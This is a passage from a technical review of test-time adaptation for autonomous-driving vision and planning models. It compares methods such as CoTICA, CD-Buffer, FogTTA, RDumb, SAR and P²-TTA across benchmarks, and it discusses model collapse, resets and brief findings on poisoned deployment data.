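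Methods have since improved. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, CoTICA, with ten earlier ones over three rounds. The table shows the frozen network and four of the methods. The weather columns give mIoU in the third round, and the last column gives the mean over all three rounds.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
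|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SegFormer-B5 | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Tent | 67.5 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 41.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| MoASE | 73.5 | 44.5 | 67.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| CoTICA | 75.4 | 44.4 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 62.9 |

CoTICA builds on the teacher and student of CoTTA but sets a separate confidence threshold for each class in each image:

threshold = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × c

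Here c is a confidence value taken from the pixels the teacher assigns to that class. If c is 0.60, the threshold is 0.95. Pixels below the threshold get a label averaged over 14 altered copies of the image, and the rest keep the teacher's direct prediction. The loss also gives more weight to classes that the network has predicted with low confidence, such as sky at night, which the frozen network tends to confuse with trees.

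CoTICA improves on the frozen network by 6.2 points, compared with 1.9 for CoTTA. It leads MoASE by only 0.7 points, and the comparison has no error margins, so the order of the top two could easily change. Of the ten earlier methods, all but Tent and DePT beat the frozen network.

Night remains the hardest condition by far. *Hybrid-TTA* (2024) attributes this to poor lighting, which makes night images differ most from the training data. Even with CoTICA, the network does much worse at night than the frozen network does in fog.

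The gains were smaller on SHIFT, where conditions change gradually. Lee and colleagues measured 49.4% for a frozen convolutional network, 50.0% with Tent, 50.8% with CoTTA and 51.3% with CoTICA.

Another option is to use a separate detector for night instead of adapting to it. For a 2023 competition on SHIFT, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell day from night (*Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*). Night images went to a detector trained on darkened pictures, and the adapting detector handled only daytime weather. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time, and sending night images to their own detector raised average precision from 48.1% to 48.5%. The report gives no score for a frozen detector, so it is unclear whether adaptation improved precision.

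### CD-Buffer: switching off bad channels and correcting the rest

Object detectors draw boxes around cars and people, which is closer to what a planner needs than a class label for every pixel. *CD-Buffer* (Song, Kim and Hwang, March 2026) adapts a convolutional detector, Faster R-CNN, without using the detector's confidence to guide the adaptation.

Before deployment, they record the typical values in each channel of the network on clear-weather images. During use, the system measures how far each channel has moved from those values, both across the whole image and around detected objects. It then responds in two ways:

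- It learns a score for each channel, with a penalty that pushes the scores of badly shifted channels down, and switches off the lowest 5%. A channel that is off has a 5% chance of being switched on again at each step.
- It adds small convolutional layers that correct the features. The correction is strongest in channels whose scores are low.

Both parts train on a loss that pulls the mean and variance of the current features back towards the recorded values. This can harm the network's training, because an empty country road can have unusual averages even in perfect weather, and forcing them to match those of a busy street would not help.

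The detector was trained on clear images from KITTI, a driving dataset, where it scored 85.75% on mAP@50. This metric measures how well a detector finds objects without false alarms, and counts a box as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The fog and rain on KITTI were artificial, with fog measured by visibility and rain by intensity. For ACDC, Song and colleagues used a version of the detector trained on Cityscapes. The table also includes ActMAD, an older method that updates all the weights to match recorded feature statistics. The recovery rates for CD-Buffer are calculated from the published scores.

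| Condition | Frozen | ActMAD | CD-Buffer | Recovery rate, CD-Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI fog, 50 m | 21.27 | 39.65 | 44.80 | 36% |
| KITTI fog, 75 m | 30.84 | 49.95 | 56.06 | 46% |
| KITTI fog, 150 m | 50.45 | 60.18 | 68.42 | 51% |
| KITTI rain, 200 mm | 47.11 | 56.37 | 63.22 | 42% |
| KITTI rain, 100 mm | 65.32 | 62.94 | 71.40 | 30% |
| KITTI rain, 75 mm | 69.03 | 64.63 | 73.03 | 24% |
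| ACDC fog | 16.50 | 18.39 | 24.45 | – |
| ACDC snow | 11.04 | 10.56 | 15.41 | – |
| ACDC rain | 7.82 | 9.78 | 13.71 | – |
| ACDC night | 4.83 | 5.56 | 8.92 | – |

Averaged over three runs, CD-Buffer scored higher than the frozen detector in every condition. It more than doubled the score in the thickest artificial fog and nearly doubled it at night on ACDC. The night score was still only 8.92, so the detector misses or misplaces most objects. Weather alone does not explain the low ACDC scores, because ACDC images also differ from Cityscapes in camera and general appearance, as Song and colleagues point out.

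Adaptation made detection worse in several cases. ActMAD scored below the frozen detector in the two lighter levels of rain and in real snow. In very light fog, with 750 metres of visibility, it lowered the score from 74.67 to 68.07. The frozen detector was already doing well there, which left little room for improvement, but ActMAD still changed every weight. In dense artificial fog on Cityscapes, updating only the normalisation layers gave a score of 8.69, compared with 11.87 for the frozen detector.

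Other methods beat CD-Buffer in some conditions. A simpler one that only adds correction layers scored higher in ACDC snow, at 17.18, and another did better in the two lighter rain conditions. Switching channels off may also matter less than the design suggests, since removing this step lowered the score in 50-metre fog by only 1.15 points.

CD-Buffer also has practical drawbacks. It adapted to batches of 16 images, and the full version cut the processing rate from 73 to 16 frames a second on a workstation graphics card. Over ten rounds of changing fog, its score at 150 metres fell from 69.93 to 63.51, a mild case of the decline that long runs can cause.

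### FogTTA: a small gain for a strong detector

*FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a much stronger detector, RF-DETR. This transformer includes DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures.

FogTTA uses a teacher and a student, like CoTTA, and the teacher is also the detector that the car relies on. For each foggy image, the process runs as follows:

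1. The teacher processes two lightly altered copies of the image and pools the boxes it finds.
2. The system discards boxes with a confidence below 0.3 and removes near-duplicates. The remaining boxes serve as labels, known as pseudo-labels.
3. The student receives a heavily altered copy, with blurring, colour changes and erased patches, and learns to reproduce those boxes.
4. The teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's.

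A threshold of 0.3 lets many wrong boxes through, so the student's loss takes account of how well its own box fits the pseudo-label:

loss = −a × [q (1 − p)^γ log p + (1 − q) p^γ log(1 − p)]

Here p is the student's confidence, q is the overlap between the two boxes, and a and γ are fixed settings. An overlap of 0.9 raises the student's confidence, and an overlap of 0.2 mostly lowers it. Poorly placed boxes therefore have less influence, but a well-placed box around a tree that the teacher labels a pedestrian still has full influence.

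Abedi and colleagues trained the RF-DETR detector on Cityscapes and used FogTTA to adapt it to Foggy Cityscapes, which has the same kind of scenes with artificial fog. The detector processed the unlabelled foggy training images once, one at a time, and was then tested on separate foggy images. It scored an mAP@50 of 57.6%, compared with 56.1% for the frozen detector and 60.8% for the same detector trained on labelled foggy images. Adaptation closed about a third of the gap between the frozen detector and the one trained with labels.

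The gain was largest for riders, at 3.1 points, and smallest for motorcycles, at 0.5. Most of the benefit depends on the confidence filter and the special loss, which limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. Without them, the overall gain shrank to 0.2 points, and the detector became worse than the frozen one at finding people, cars and motorcycles.

An improvement of 1.5 points in a single comparison without error margins is weak evidence. Abedi and colleagues also compared several values for the filters and reported the best, which required labels. They did not test real fog, rain, snow or night. They scored the detector after it had adapted, so the results do not show how well it worked during its first minutes in fog.

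### Ordinary drives

Weather tests focus on conditions in which a frozen network struggles. A car spends most of its time in fairly normal conditions, where an adapting network also changes its weights.

*AR-TTA* (Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on CLAD-C, a set of road images in the order cameras recorded them. Weather, light, location and traffic change as they would on real drives. The network learned to classify objects from the first sequence and then adapted through five more, with 17,092 images in total. A second test, SHIFT-C, used 380,667 simulated images that moved through 14 combinations of weather and time of day. Each update used a batch of ten images. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications and includes two tests on artificial corruptions for comparison.

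| Method | CIFAR-10-C (artificial) | ImageNet-C (artificial) | CLAD-C (real drives) | SHIFT-C (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 56.5 | 18.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| Recomputed averages | 75.0 | 26.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Tent | 76.7 | 29.2 | 71.5 | 82.7 |
| CoTTA | 75.7 | 15.5 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| RMT | 83.1 | 30.5 | 75.3 | 95.9 |
| AR-TTA | 78.8 | 32.0 | 83.7 | 94.8 |

Sójka and colleagues compared six existing methods, including two that the table leaves out. All six beat the frozen network on CIFAR-10-C, and five did so on ImageNet-C. None beat it on the real drives. Only RMT beat it on SHIFT-C, and RMT had access to the whole labelled training set during use.

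On CLAD-C, CoTTA lost accuracy mostly on daytime images, the familiar condition, where it scored 72.4% compared with 86.6% for the frozen network. On night images, the unfamiliar condition, it scored 72.9%, slightly above the frozen network's 71.2%. CoTTA also did worse on rare classes. When every class counted equally, its accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 57.6% for the frozen network.

Small batches of similar images explain much of this. If eight of ten consecutive pictures show cars, the fresh averages describe cars more than they describe the light or the weather. AR-TTA, the method that Sójka and colleagues propose, therefore mixes old and new:

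average used = (1 − β) × stored average + β × current average

The weight β is close to zero when the two are similar and rises as they differ more. Adding this rule to a basic teacher and student raised accuracy on CLAD-C from 71.1% to 83.8%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. AR-TTA also mixes in examples from a memory of 2,000 labelled training images. This did not clearly change overall accuracy on CLAD-C but may have helped with the rarer classes.

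AR-TTA beat the frozen network by 2.4 points on real drives and 1.3 on simulated ones. The same researchers adapted the benchmark and designed the winning method, so an independent test would be useful. Their results for the older methods are harder to dismiss, because a gap of ten points is unlikely to come from tuning alone. Those results also fit CD-Buffer's tests, where ActMAD helped in thick fog and did harm in light fog. Both sets of results suggest that a car should adapt little, or not at all, until it has good evidence that conditions have changed.

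### What a better frozen network gains

Engineers can also improve the network before deployment. Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, on Cityscapes-C, which adds artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow to Cityscapes. DeepLabV3+ is an older convolutional network, and SegFormer-B5 is a newer transformer. The weather columns show mIoU in the first round, and the last column shows the mean over ten rounds.

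| Network | Brightness | Fog | Frost | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, frozen | 60.4 | 54.3 | 30.0 | 4.1 | 37.2 |
| DeepLabV3+, recomputed averages | 69.1 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 39.1 | 53.6 |
| SegFormer-B5, frozen | 75.7 | 67.3 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 53.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 with CoTICA | 79.2 | 73.9 | 39.8 | 47.5 | 60.3 |

Replacing the old convolutional network with a frozen transformer raised the mean by 16.4 points, exactly as much as recomputing the convolutional network's averages. The frozen transformer was better in fog and bright light, while the adapted convolutional network was better in frost. Adapting the transformer added only 6.7 points, even with a much more elaborate method.

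Among detectors, the choice of network matters more than adaptation. In tests by Abedi and colleagues, a frozen RF-DETR scored 56.1% in artificial fog, while the best of seven earlier adapted detectors scored 45.5%. That 10.6-point gap is about seven times the 1.5 points that FogTTA added. The detectors differ in design, pretraining and training method, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the gap. CD-Buffer's detector scored only 24.75% on clear Cityscapes images, less than half of RF-DETR's score in fog. CD-Buffer's large relative gains on ACDC may therefore be a poor guide to what it would add to a strong detector.

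A transformer can perform worse than a convolutional network, even with adaptation. In the lightest artificial rain, Song and colleagues' detector with a transformer called Swin-T scored 31.88 without adaptation and 40.06 with CD-Buffer. Their convolutional detector scored 69.03 in the same rain without adaptation.

For their tests on ACDC, Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a single network design, SegFormer-B5. The version trained on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* scored 37.7% when frozen and 39.6% with CoTICA. The version trained on real street scenes from Cityscapes scored 56.7% without adaptation. Training on real images instead of game images therefore raised the frozen score by 19 points in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, even though all of the Cityscapes images showed clear days.

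## When continued adaptation makes a model worse

A vision model that keeps adapting to unlabelled images can become less accurate than it was when it was installed. In the longest tests so far, this happened with most adaptation methods, often after they had done well at first. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found in *RDumb* that simply restoring the original weights at regular intervals worked as well as or better than more elaborate methods in nearly every test.

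### How errors compound

A network may give a patch of snow-covered pavement a 70% probability of being road. If it then trains on that prediction, it becomes more confident in the mistake. It may now also classify a second snowy patch as road, even though the original network would have narrowly recognised it as pavement. That patch then becomes another training example for the same mistake.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) reproduced this loop in a very small simulation. There are two equally common kinds of object, one with readings scattered around 0 and the other with readings scattered around 2. A classifier starts with the correct average for each class and assigns each new reading to the class that fits it better. After each batch of ten readings, it moves each class's average 5% of the way towards the readings just assigned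 to that class.

Without added label errors, this classifier stays accurate. Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of its correct labels for the second class, so that some readings near 2 counted towards the first class. These readings pulled the first class's average upwards, which moved the dividing line up and put more readings from the second class on the wrong side. Eventually the classifier assigned all the data to the first class, whose average was then 1.

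Hoang and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it has stopped predicting some classes that still occur. Press and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any model whose accuracy has fallen below that of the same model without adaptation, which includes milder failures.

Similar classes tend to merge first. When one adapting network collapsed in tests by Hoang and colleagues, it labelled almost every animal "deer" and other vehicles "airplane". On a street, riders and pedestrians would probably be among the first classes to merge.

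Accuracy can improve early in adaptation and still collapse later. Press and colleagues ran Tent, which makes a network's predictions more confident, on a toy problem with two classes and two levels of noise. Accuracy rose and stayed high with moderate noise, but with heavy noise it rose and then fell while the predictions kept getting more confident. In a real network, the weights also grew without limit, but this became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size gives no useful warning.

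CoTTA's slowly changing teacher was meant to break the loop. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that it only delays the problem. After n updates,

teacher = αⁿ × original weights + (1 − α) × Σ αⁿ⁻ⁱ × student's weights after update i

where α is again 0.999 and the sum runs over all updates so far. The direct share of the original weights is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. A car that updates ten times a second would get there in just over eight minutes. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their mistakes.

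To isolate this effect, Sójka and colleagues reduced CoTTA to the teacher, the student and the loss that makes their predictions agree. On one pass through ImageNet-C, the set of artificially damaged photographs, accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. Over 20 passes, it averaged 7.9%. When they froze the teacher and let only the student learn, accuracy was 28.8% on one pass and averaged 31.3% over 20.

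### The RDumb experiment

Most earlier benchmarks were too short to show such a decline, so Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark whose runs each contain 7.5 million images, or about 69 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Each image has two kinds of artificial corruption, and one fades as the other grows over successive images. The researchers chose the combinations to keep a fixed network's accuracy roughly constant throughout a run, so a fall in an adapting network's accuracy can't be blamed on harder images.

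RDumb builds on ETA, a method that raises the model's confidence in its predictions but skips images whose predictions are too uncertain or that are too similar to earlier images. RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, each on a batch of 64 images. EATA also builds on ETA and adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their original values. The table gives the mean accuracy of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, over nine runs at each level of difficulty.

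| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed averages only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Three other methods fell below the unadapted network at every level. EATA stayed above the unadapted network with ResNet-50 but not with a standard vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% at medium difficulty, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb. Resetting the model, as RDumb does, does not always prevent this. With Swin, another transformer, RDumb scored 8.0% at the hard level, compared with 9.3% for the unadapted network.

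Recomputing the normalisation averages never did harm in this test. It starts afresh with each batch, so mistakes cannot build up. But it depends on well-mixed batches, and it lowered the score by ten points on the ordered road images of CLAD-C.

Resets work because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates, or 12,500 images, so RDumb needs roughly a fifth of each cycle to regain that accuracy after a reset. The exact interval matters little unless it is very short. On a separate tuning set, accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, but 42.1% with 125.

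At 30 frames a second, a video camera records 12,500 images in about seven minutes and a full cycle in 36 minutes. A real car might need longer to readapt, because consecutive frames contain less new information than separate photographs.

The main lesson of CCC for driving research is that a short test can miss a later decline. Ten rounds of ACDC, the real-weather street images, total 16,000 images, only slightly more than ETA needed to reach its peak, so a test of that length could easily end before a decline begins. The comparison is rough because methods differ in how often they update. CCC is also not a driving test, and a model with 1.5% accuracy would be unusable in a car.

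### When the same conditions return

A commuter's car drives in the dark every evening and perhaps in fog every few mornings. Each time a condition returns, the network's performance shows whether it has kept or forgotten what it learned. Hoang and colleagues simulated this repetition by taking networks through the same sequence of image corruptions 20 times, with the images grouped so that a few classes dominated each batch.

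RoTTA is a teacher-student method designed for such uneven batches. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small damaged photographs, its error rate was 24.6% on the first visit, compared with 43.5% without adaptation. By the seventh visit it had lost this advantage, and by the twentieth its error rate was 70.3%. A newer method, TRIBE, had the lowest error rate throughout the 20 visits, but its error rate rose sharply when the test was extended to 40.

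PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues propose, adapts more cautiously as the network drifts. It compares the current average features of each predicted class with those recorded before deployment:

drift = 1 − exp(−D)

Here D is the squared distance between the two averages, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The teacher's update rate is 0.001 × (1 − drift), so a drift of 0.2 gives 0.0008 and a drift of 0.9 gives 0.0001. The penalty for moving away from the original weights grows with drift, and a second loss keeps the predictions close to those of the original network. PeTTA's error stayed between 22.3% and 24.3% on all 20 visits. Hoang and colleagues say that this kind of restraint can't guarantee that errors won't accumulate.

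They also reported that PeTTA beat RDumb on CCC, with an average error of 64%, compared with 75% for RDumb and 83% without adaptation. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found the opposite when they reran the methods. At medium difficulty, the error was again 83% without adaptation, but 77% with PeTTA and 61% with ETA using RDumb's resets.

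The reset interval may explain part of this. Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas the original resets after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. If they used the shorter interval, RDumb had only about 16 updates between resets, far fewer than the 200 it needs. The shorter interval would not explain why PeTTA did so much worse in the rerun.

Other results also depend on the set-up. At the hard level of CCC, Press and colleagues measured 8.7% accuracy for EATA, but Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%, below the unadapted network's 1.3%. Tent did not collapse over 100 million images from CIFAR-10-C in tests by Press and colleagues, but in those by Sójka and colleagues it averaged 20.1% over 20 passes through the same benchmark, compared with 56.5% without adaptation. A tenfold increase in the learning rate alone cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 4.1%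 on repeated ImageNet-C. Engineers can't tune such settings on the road because they have no labels there.

The finding that many methods collapse in long tests has held up better than the rankings of those methods. The 2026 studies by Lim and colleagues and Sójka and colleagues both observed such collapses, but their results for periodic resets were more mixed. Sójka and colleagues found that RDumb had the best average accuracy with batches of 64 images, but not with batches of 10. Lim and colleagues found that periodic resets greatly improved ETA but slightly lowered the accuracy of several other methods at the easy and medium levels of CCC.

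### Why video is harder

CCC presents its photographs in random order, so a batch of 64 contains many different subjects. In driving, 64 consecutive camera frames cover about two seconds and may all show the back of the same lorry.

Similar neighbouring frames are a problem for batch normalisation. Suppose one channel responds to lorries, averaging 0.2 in mixed traffic and 0.9 when a lorry fills the view. If the network recomputes its averages from the current batch, it subtracts 0.9 from 0.9, and the evidence of the lorry disappears. Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their averages across channels within a single image, so the lorry channel still stands out from the others, whatever the neighbouring frames show.

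Niu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), using severe corruptions from ImageNet-C. They presented the images one class after another, then one at a time, then with 15 kinds of corruption mixed together. The table gives accuracy for Tent and for SAR, the method they designed for networks with group or layer normalisation.

| Network | Test | No adaptation | Tent | SAR |
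|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Class by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | – |
| | One at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | – |
| | Mixed damage | 18.0% | 2.3% | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Class by class | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% |
| | One at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% |
| | Mixed damage | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | Class by class | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
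| | One at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| | Mixed damage | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

Tent left the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation almost unusable, while the ResNet-50 with group normalisation lost much less accuracy. These two networks make the fairest comparison, because the transformer differs from them in many ways besides normalisation.

Steadier networks can still collapse. When images arrived in class order, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy in fog from 47.4% to 69.3% but lowered it in snow from 15.8% to 7.7%. Niu and colleagues traced such failures to images that produce very large gradients. During a collapse, the gradients suddenly grew and then shrank almost to nothing. By then, the network was assigning every image to one class.

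SAR has three safeguards:

1. It skips images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, which removes many of those with large gradients.
2. For the remaining images, it computes the gradient after a small change to the weights in the direction that raises entropy most. This steers the network towards weights that a bad update is less likely to upset.
3. If the running average of entropy becomes suspiciously low, it restores the original weights, because a collapsed network is confident about everything.

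The third safeguard, the reset, made the largest difference to the transformer in snow. The first two safeguards alone gave an accuracy of 19.7%, and adding the reset raised it to 49.1%. However, SAR lowered accuracy in snow from 40.4% to 23.9% on a model with group normalisation when the images came in class order.

Two years later, many of the same researchers extended the method in *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They found that in collapsing networks, bias towards particular classes began to grow early, while the features became highly correlated once collapse set in. Their findings add detail but are not an independent check. Sójka and colleagues tested the effect of batch size independently. When they cut batches from 64 images to 10, CoTTA's average accuracy over five long tests fell from 42.7% to 16.9%, and RDumb's fell from 53.3% to 46.2%.

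### The price of each remedy

A full reset also discards useful learning. Lim and colleagues ran ROID, one of the more stable methods, through the same four severe corruptions 20 times. With periodic resets, accuracy barely changed, from 35.6% in the first round to 35.8% in the last. With their own method, which resets only part of the network, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

A fixed schedule can also reset the model at a bad moment. A car's model that has spent half an hour adapting to a blizzard could go back to its clear-weather weights while it is still snowing. In one run at the hard level of CCC, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When Lim and colleagues made the length of each corruption unpredictable, the resets slightly lowered accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

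Lim and colleagues' method instead resets when predictions become concentrated on fewer classes than usual. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first, and includes more layers if the concentration is severe. At the hard level of CCC, it raised ROID's accuracy to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets. However, they chose its settings on a small part of that same level, so this comparison may favour it.

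On a motorway full of lorries, a network's predictions also concentrate on a few classes, which could trigger a reset when nothing is wrong. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and sometimes helped, but they tested on photographs, and a car would have to keep driving while its network readapted.

Anchoring keeps the adapting network close to the original, which limits both the damage and the benefit. Sójka and colleagues froze the teachers in four existing methods and tested them on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. The methods scored at least one point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 cases with their usual moving teachers, and in three with frozen ones. To measure forgetting directly, they also tracked the share of images that the original network had classified correctly and the adapted one got wrong. In most tests this share kept growing with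 a moving teacher, but it stayed level with a frozen one.

Freezing CoTTA's teacher lowered accuracy most where CoTTA had been working well. With batches of 64, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 35.4% on repeated ImageNet-C, and from 50.5% to 39.5% on a set of drawings and other renditions. But a frozen teacher may do better over longer runs. A CoTTA teacher that changed ten times more slowly than usual beat the frozen one over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, but fell well below it over 100.

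The benefit of anchoring also depends on what engineers anchor. Hoang and colleagues found that a fixed penalty on changes to the weights barely affected the error on CIFAR-10-C, which stayed at 42–43%. Keeping the predictions close to the original network's reduced it to 25.4%. But anchoring predictions also preserves the original network's errors, so it helps least in conditions where that network is usually wrong.

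Filtering has a different weakness. The images that make a network most uncertain are often the ones it most needs to learn from, so a filter like SAR's would probably skip an overturned lorry that the network has never seen from below. It would also let confident mistakes through. For Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, SAR's threshold would be 0.4 × ln 19, or about 1.18. The snowy pavement that the network rates as 70% road has an entropy of 0.61, so it would pass the filter and reinforce the error.

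### Poisoned deployment data

All of these failures can happen without tampering. Tampering adds a further risk because an adapting network can learn from a manipulated image and then make errors on ordinary ones. If a model has fixed weights and processes each image separately, a manipulated image affects only the prediction for that image.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that accuracy fell gradually as the number of poisoned images grew. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers attackers with more realistic limits, who cannot access the network while it adapts. It describes adaptation during use as highly risky.

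There is less evidence on defences. *MedBN* (2024) tested an earlier defence for adapting models and found that it had only a limited effect. It proposes another that engineers can add to most adaptation methods, but this was tested by its own designers and still needs testing by people trying to defeat it. Periodic resets would remove whatever the network had learned from poisoned images, but would not stop it from learning the same thing again.

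## Adapting a whole driving model, from camera to planned path

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a planned path, so any change to its perception can also change where the car goes. Fang and colleagues designed P²-TTA to adapt such models using how confident their perception is and how closely their earlier plans match the car's actual motion. On recorded drives with heavy artificial noise, it recovered about a third of the lost planning accuracy. There is much less evidence from cars that follow their own plans, and comparing plans with motion should be less useful there.

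### Why confident perception need not give a safe plan

Adaptation can make wrong detections more confident, and it can also worsen the planned path even when it improves perception. The planner takes features from inside the perception network as input, and it was trained on those features as they were before adaptation. An update that improves the detections also changes the features, and the entropy loss doesn't measure how that change affects the planned path.

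The loss also averages over all the objects the model may have detected, wherever they are. Suppose the model assigns 80% confidence to each of nine parked cars behind the vehicle and to one pedestrian ahead. An update raises its confidence in the parked cars to 95% and lowers its confidence in the pedestrian to 50%. The loss, which is the average entropy, falls from 0.50 to 0.25, even though the model's output no longer indicates whether anyone is in the road.

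### One update of P²-TTA

At each new frame, P²-TTA tries to reduce

loss = average perception entropy + λ × (predicted position − observed position)²

The observed position is where the car is now. The predicted position is where the model, given the previous frame, plans for the car to be now. Fang and colleagues set λ to 1.

An update then takes four steps:

1. The system computes the gradient of the loss and proposes new scales and biases for selected normalisation layers.
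2. It limits each proposed value to within 0.005 of a running average of earlier values.
3. It reruns the previous frame with the proposed values. If the predicted position is now closer to the observed one, it keeps them. Otherwise it restores the old values.
4. It moves the running average 20% of the way towards the values now in use.

Suppose the model predicted that the car would be 0.40 metres left of the lane's centre, but the car is 0.10 metres left. The squared error is 0.09. If the proposed values give a prediction of 0.25 metres, the squared error falls to 0.0225 and the system accepts them. If they give 0.45 metres, the squared error rises to 0.1225 and the system rejects them.

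The limit in step 2 restricts how fast the weights can move but not how far they can get from their original values, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. If every update pushes a weight against the limit in the same direction, the running average moves by 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 each time. After 1,000 such updates, the weight has moved by about 1, the usual initial value of a normalisation scale.

The acceptance test also checks only one point of one earlier plan and ignores everything else on the road. It could accept an update that makes the model predict the car's current position more accurately but steer the car into a cyclist two seconds later.

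### Results on recorded drives

Fang and colleagues tested six driving models on nuScenes with artificially damaged images. The table gives the mean recovery rates.

| Condition | Path error (L2) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Position and heading errors with motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

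The 80% recovery rate for fog makes adaptation look more useful than it was, because fog did little damage in the first place. It raised DiffusionDrive's path error by only about 5 centimetres, and adaptation removed about 4 of them.

On NAVSIM, adaptation regained on average 9.3% of the points that each of seven planners lost under severe noise. DriveVLA-W0 raised that average because it lost only 1.0 point and regained 0.3, or 30%. The other six planners averaged 5.9%. Adaptation had little chance to help in this test because the system made only one update, from three recorded observations, before resetting the weights.

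Severe noise raised UniAD's path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25 metres, which reversed 29.5% of the increase. The collision rate, the share of plans that would hit something in the recorded scene, rose from 0.29% to 0.95% with the noise and fell to 0.72% after adaptation, which reversed 34.8% of the increase. The adapted model's collision rate was still about 2.5 times its rate on clean images.

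Fang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and repeated the UniAD test. In the table, "safeguards" means the running average, the step limit and the acceptance test.

| Version | Recovery, path error | Recovery, collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals, no safeguards | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Perception entropy only, with safeguards | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Motion signal only, with safeguards | 20.2% | −6.3% |
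| Full method without the running average | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Full method without the step limit | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| Full method without the acceptance test | 21.5% | −1.5% |
| Full method | 29.5% | 34.8% |

Without the acceptance test, the collision rate was 0.96%, compared with 0.95% with no adaptation. The benefit of adapting had disappeared, though a difference this small is not evidence of harm. With the motion signal alone, the planned paths came closer to the human driver's, but the collision rate rose to 0.99%, so lower path error does not reliably mean fewer collisions. Fang and colleagues averaged three runs but did not report how much the runs differed, so small differences in this table may be due to chance.

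The motion signal also helped older methods. Tent recovered 2.3% of UniAD's lost path accuracy with its usual entropy loss and 15.6% with the two-part loss. With the two-part loss, one version of EATA had a collision rate of 0.73%, almost equal to P²-TTA's 0.72%, but its path error was higher, at 1.35 metres. The safeguards in P²-TTA therefore mainly improved the path.

### A real change of city, and very short runs

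In one test of a real shift rather than artificial damage, Fang and colleagues trained another model, SparseDrive, only on drives in Boston and tested it on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. In the One-North district, adaptation reduced its path error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres and its collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. In Holland Village, the path error fell only from 1.32 to 1.25 metres. Its path error in Boston was 0.61 metres, so most of the increase in error remained in both districts after adaptation.

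On clean images, adaptation also lowered path error by 1.9% and the collision rate by 3.4% on average across five models. This is encouraging because several camera methods had worsened networks that already worked well.

But the system returned to the original weights after each nuScenes scene, which lasts only about 20 seconds. In long image tests, models often took hundreds or thousands of updates to collapse. A test that varied the image contrast was also short, as the damage grew for ten frames and faded over another ten. These experiments can't show how P²-TTA would affect a model over an hour's drive.

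Even within such short scenes, adaptation sometimes made the plan worse. In one published case, with non-default settings, the adapted path overshot to the other side of the human driver's path. In another, the path became smoother but less accurate. Adaptation tended to help most in scenes where the original error was largest, which supports adapting only when there is a substantial problem.

### When the car follows its own plan

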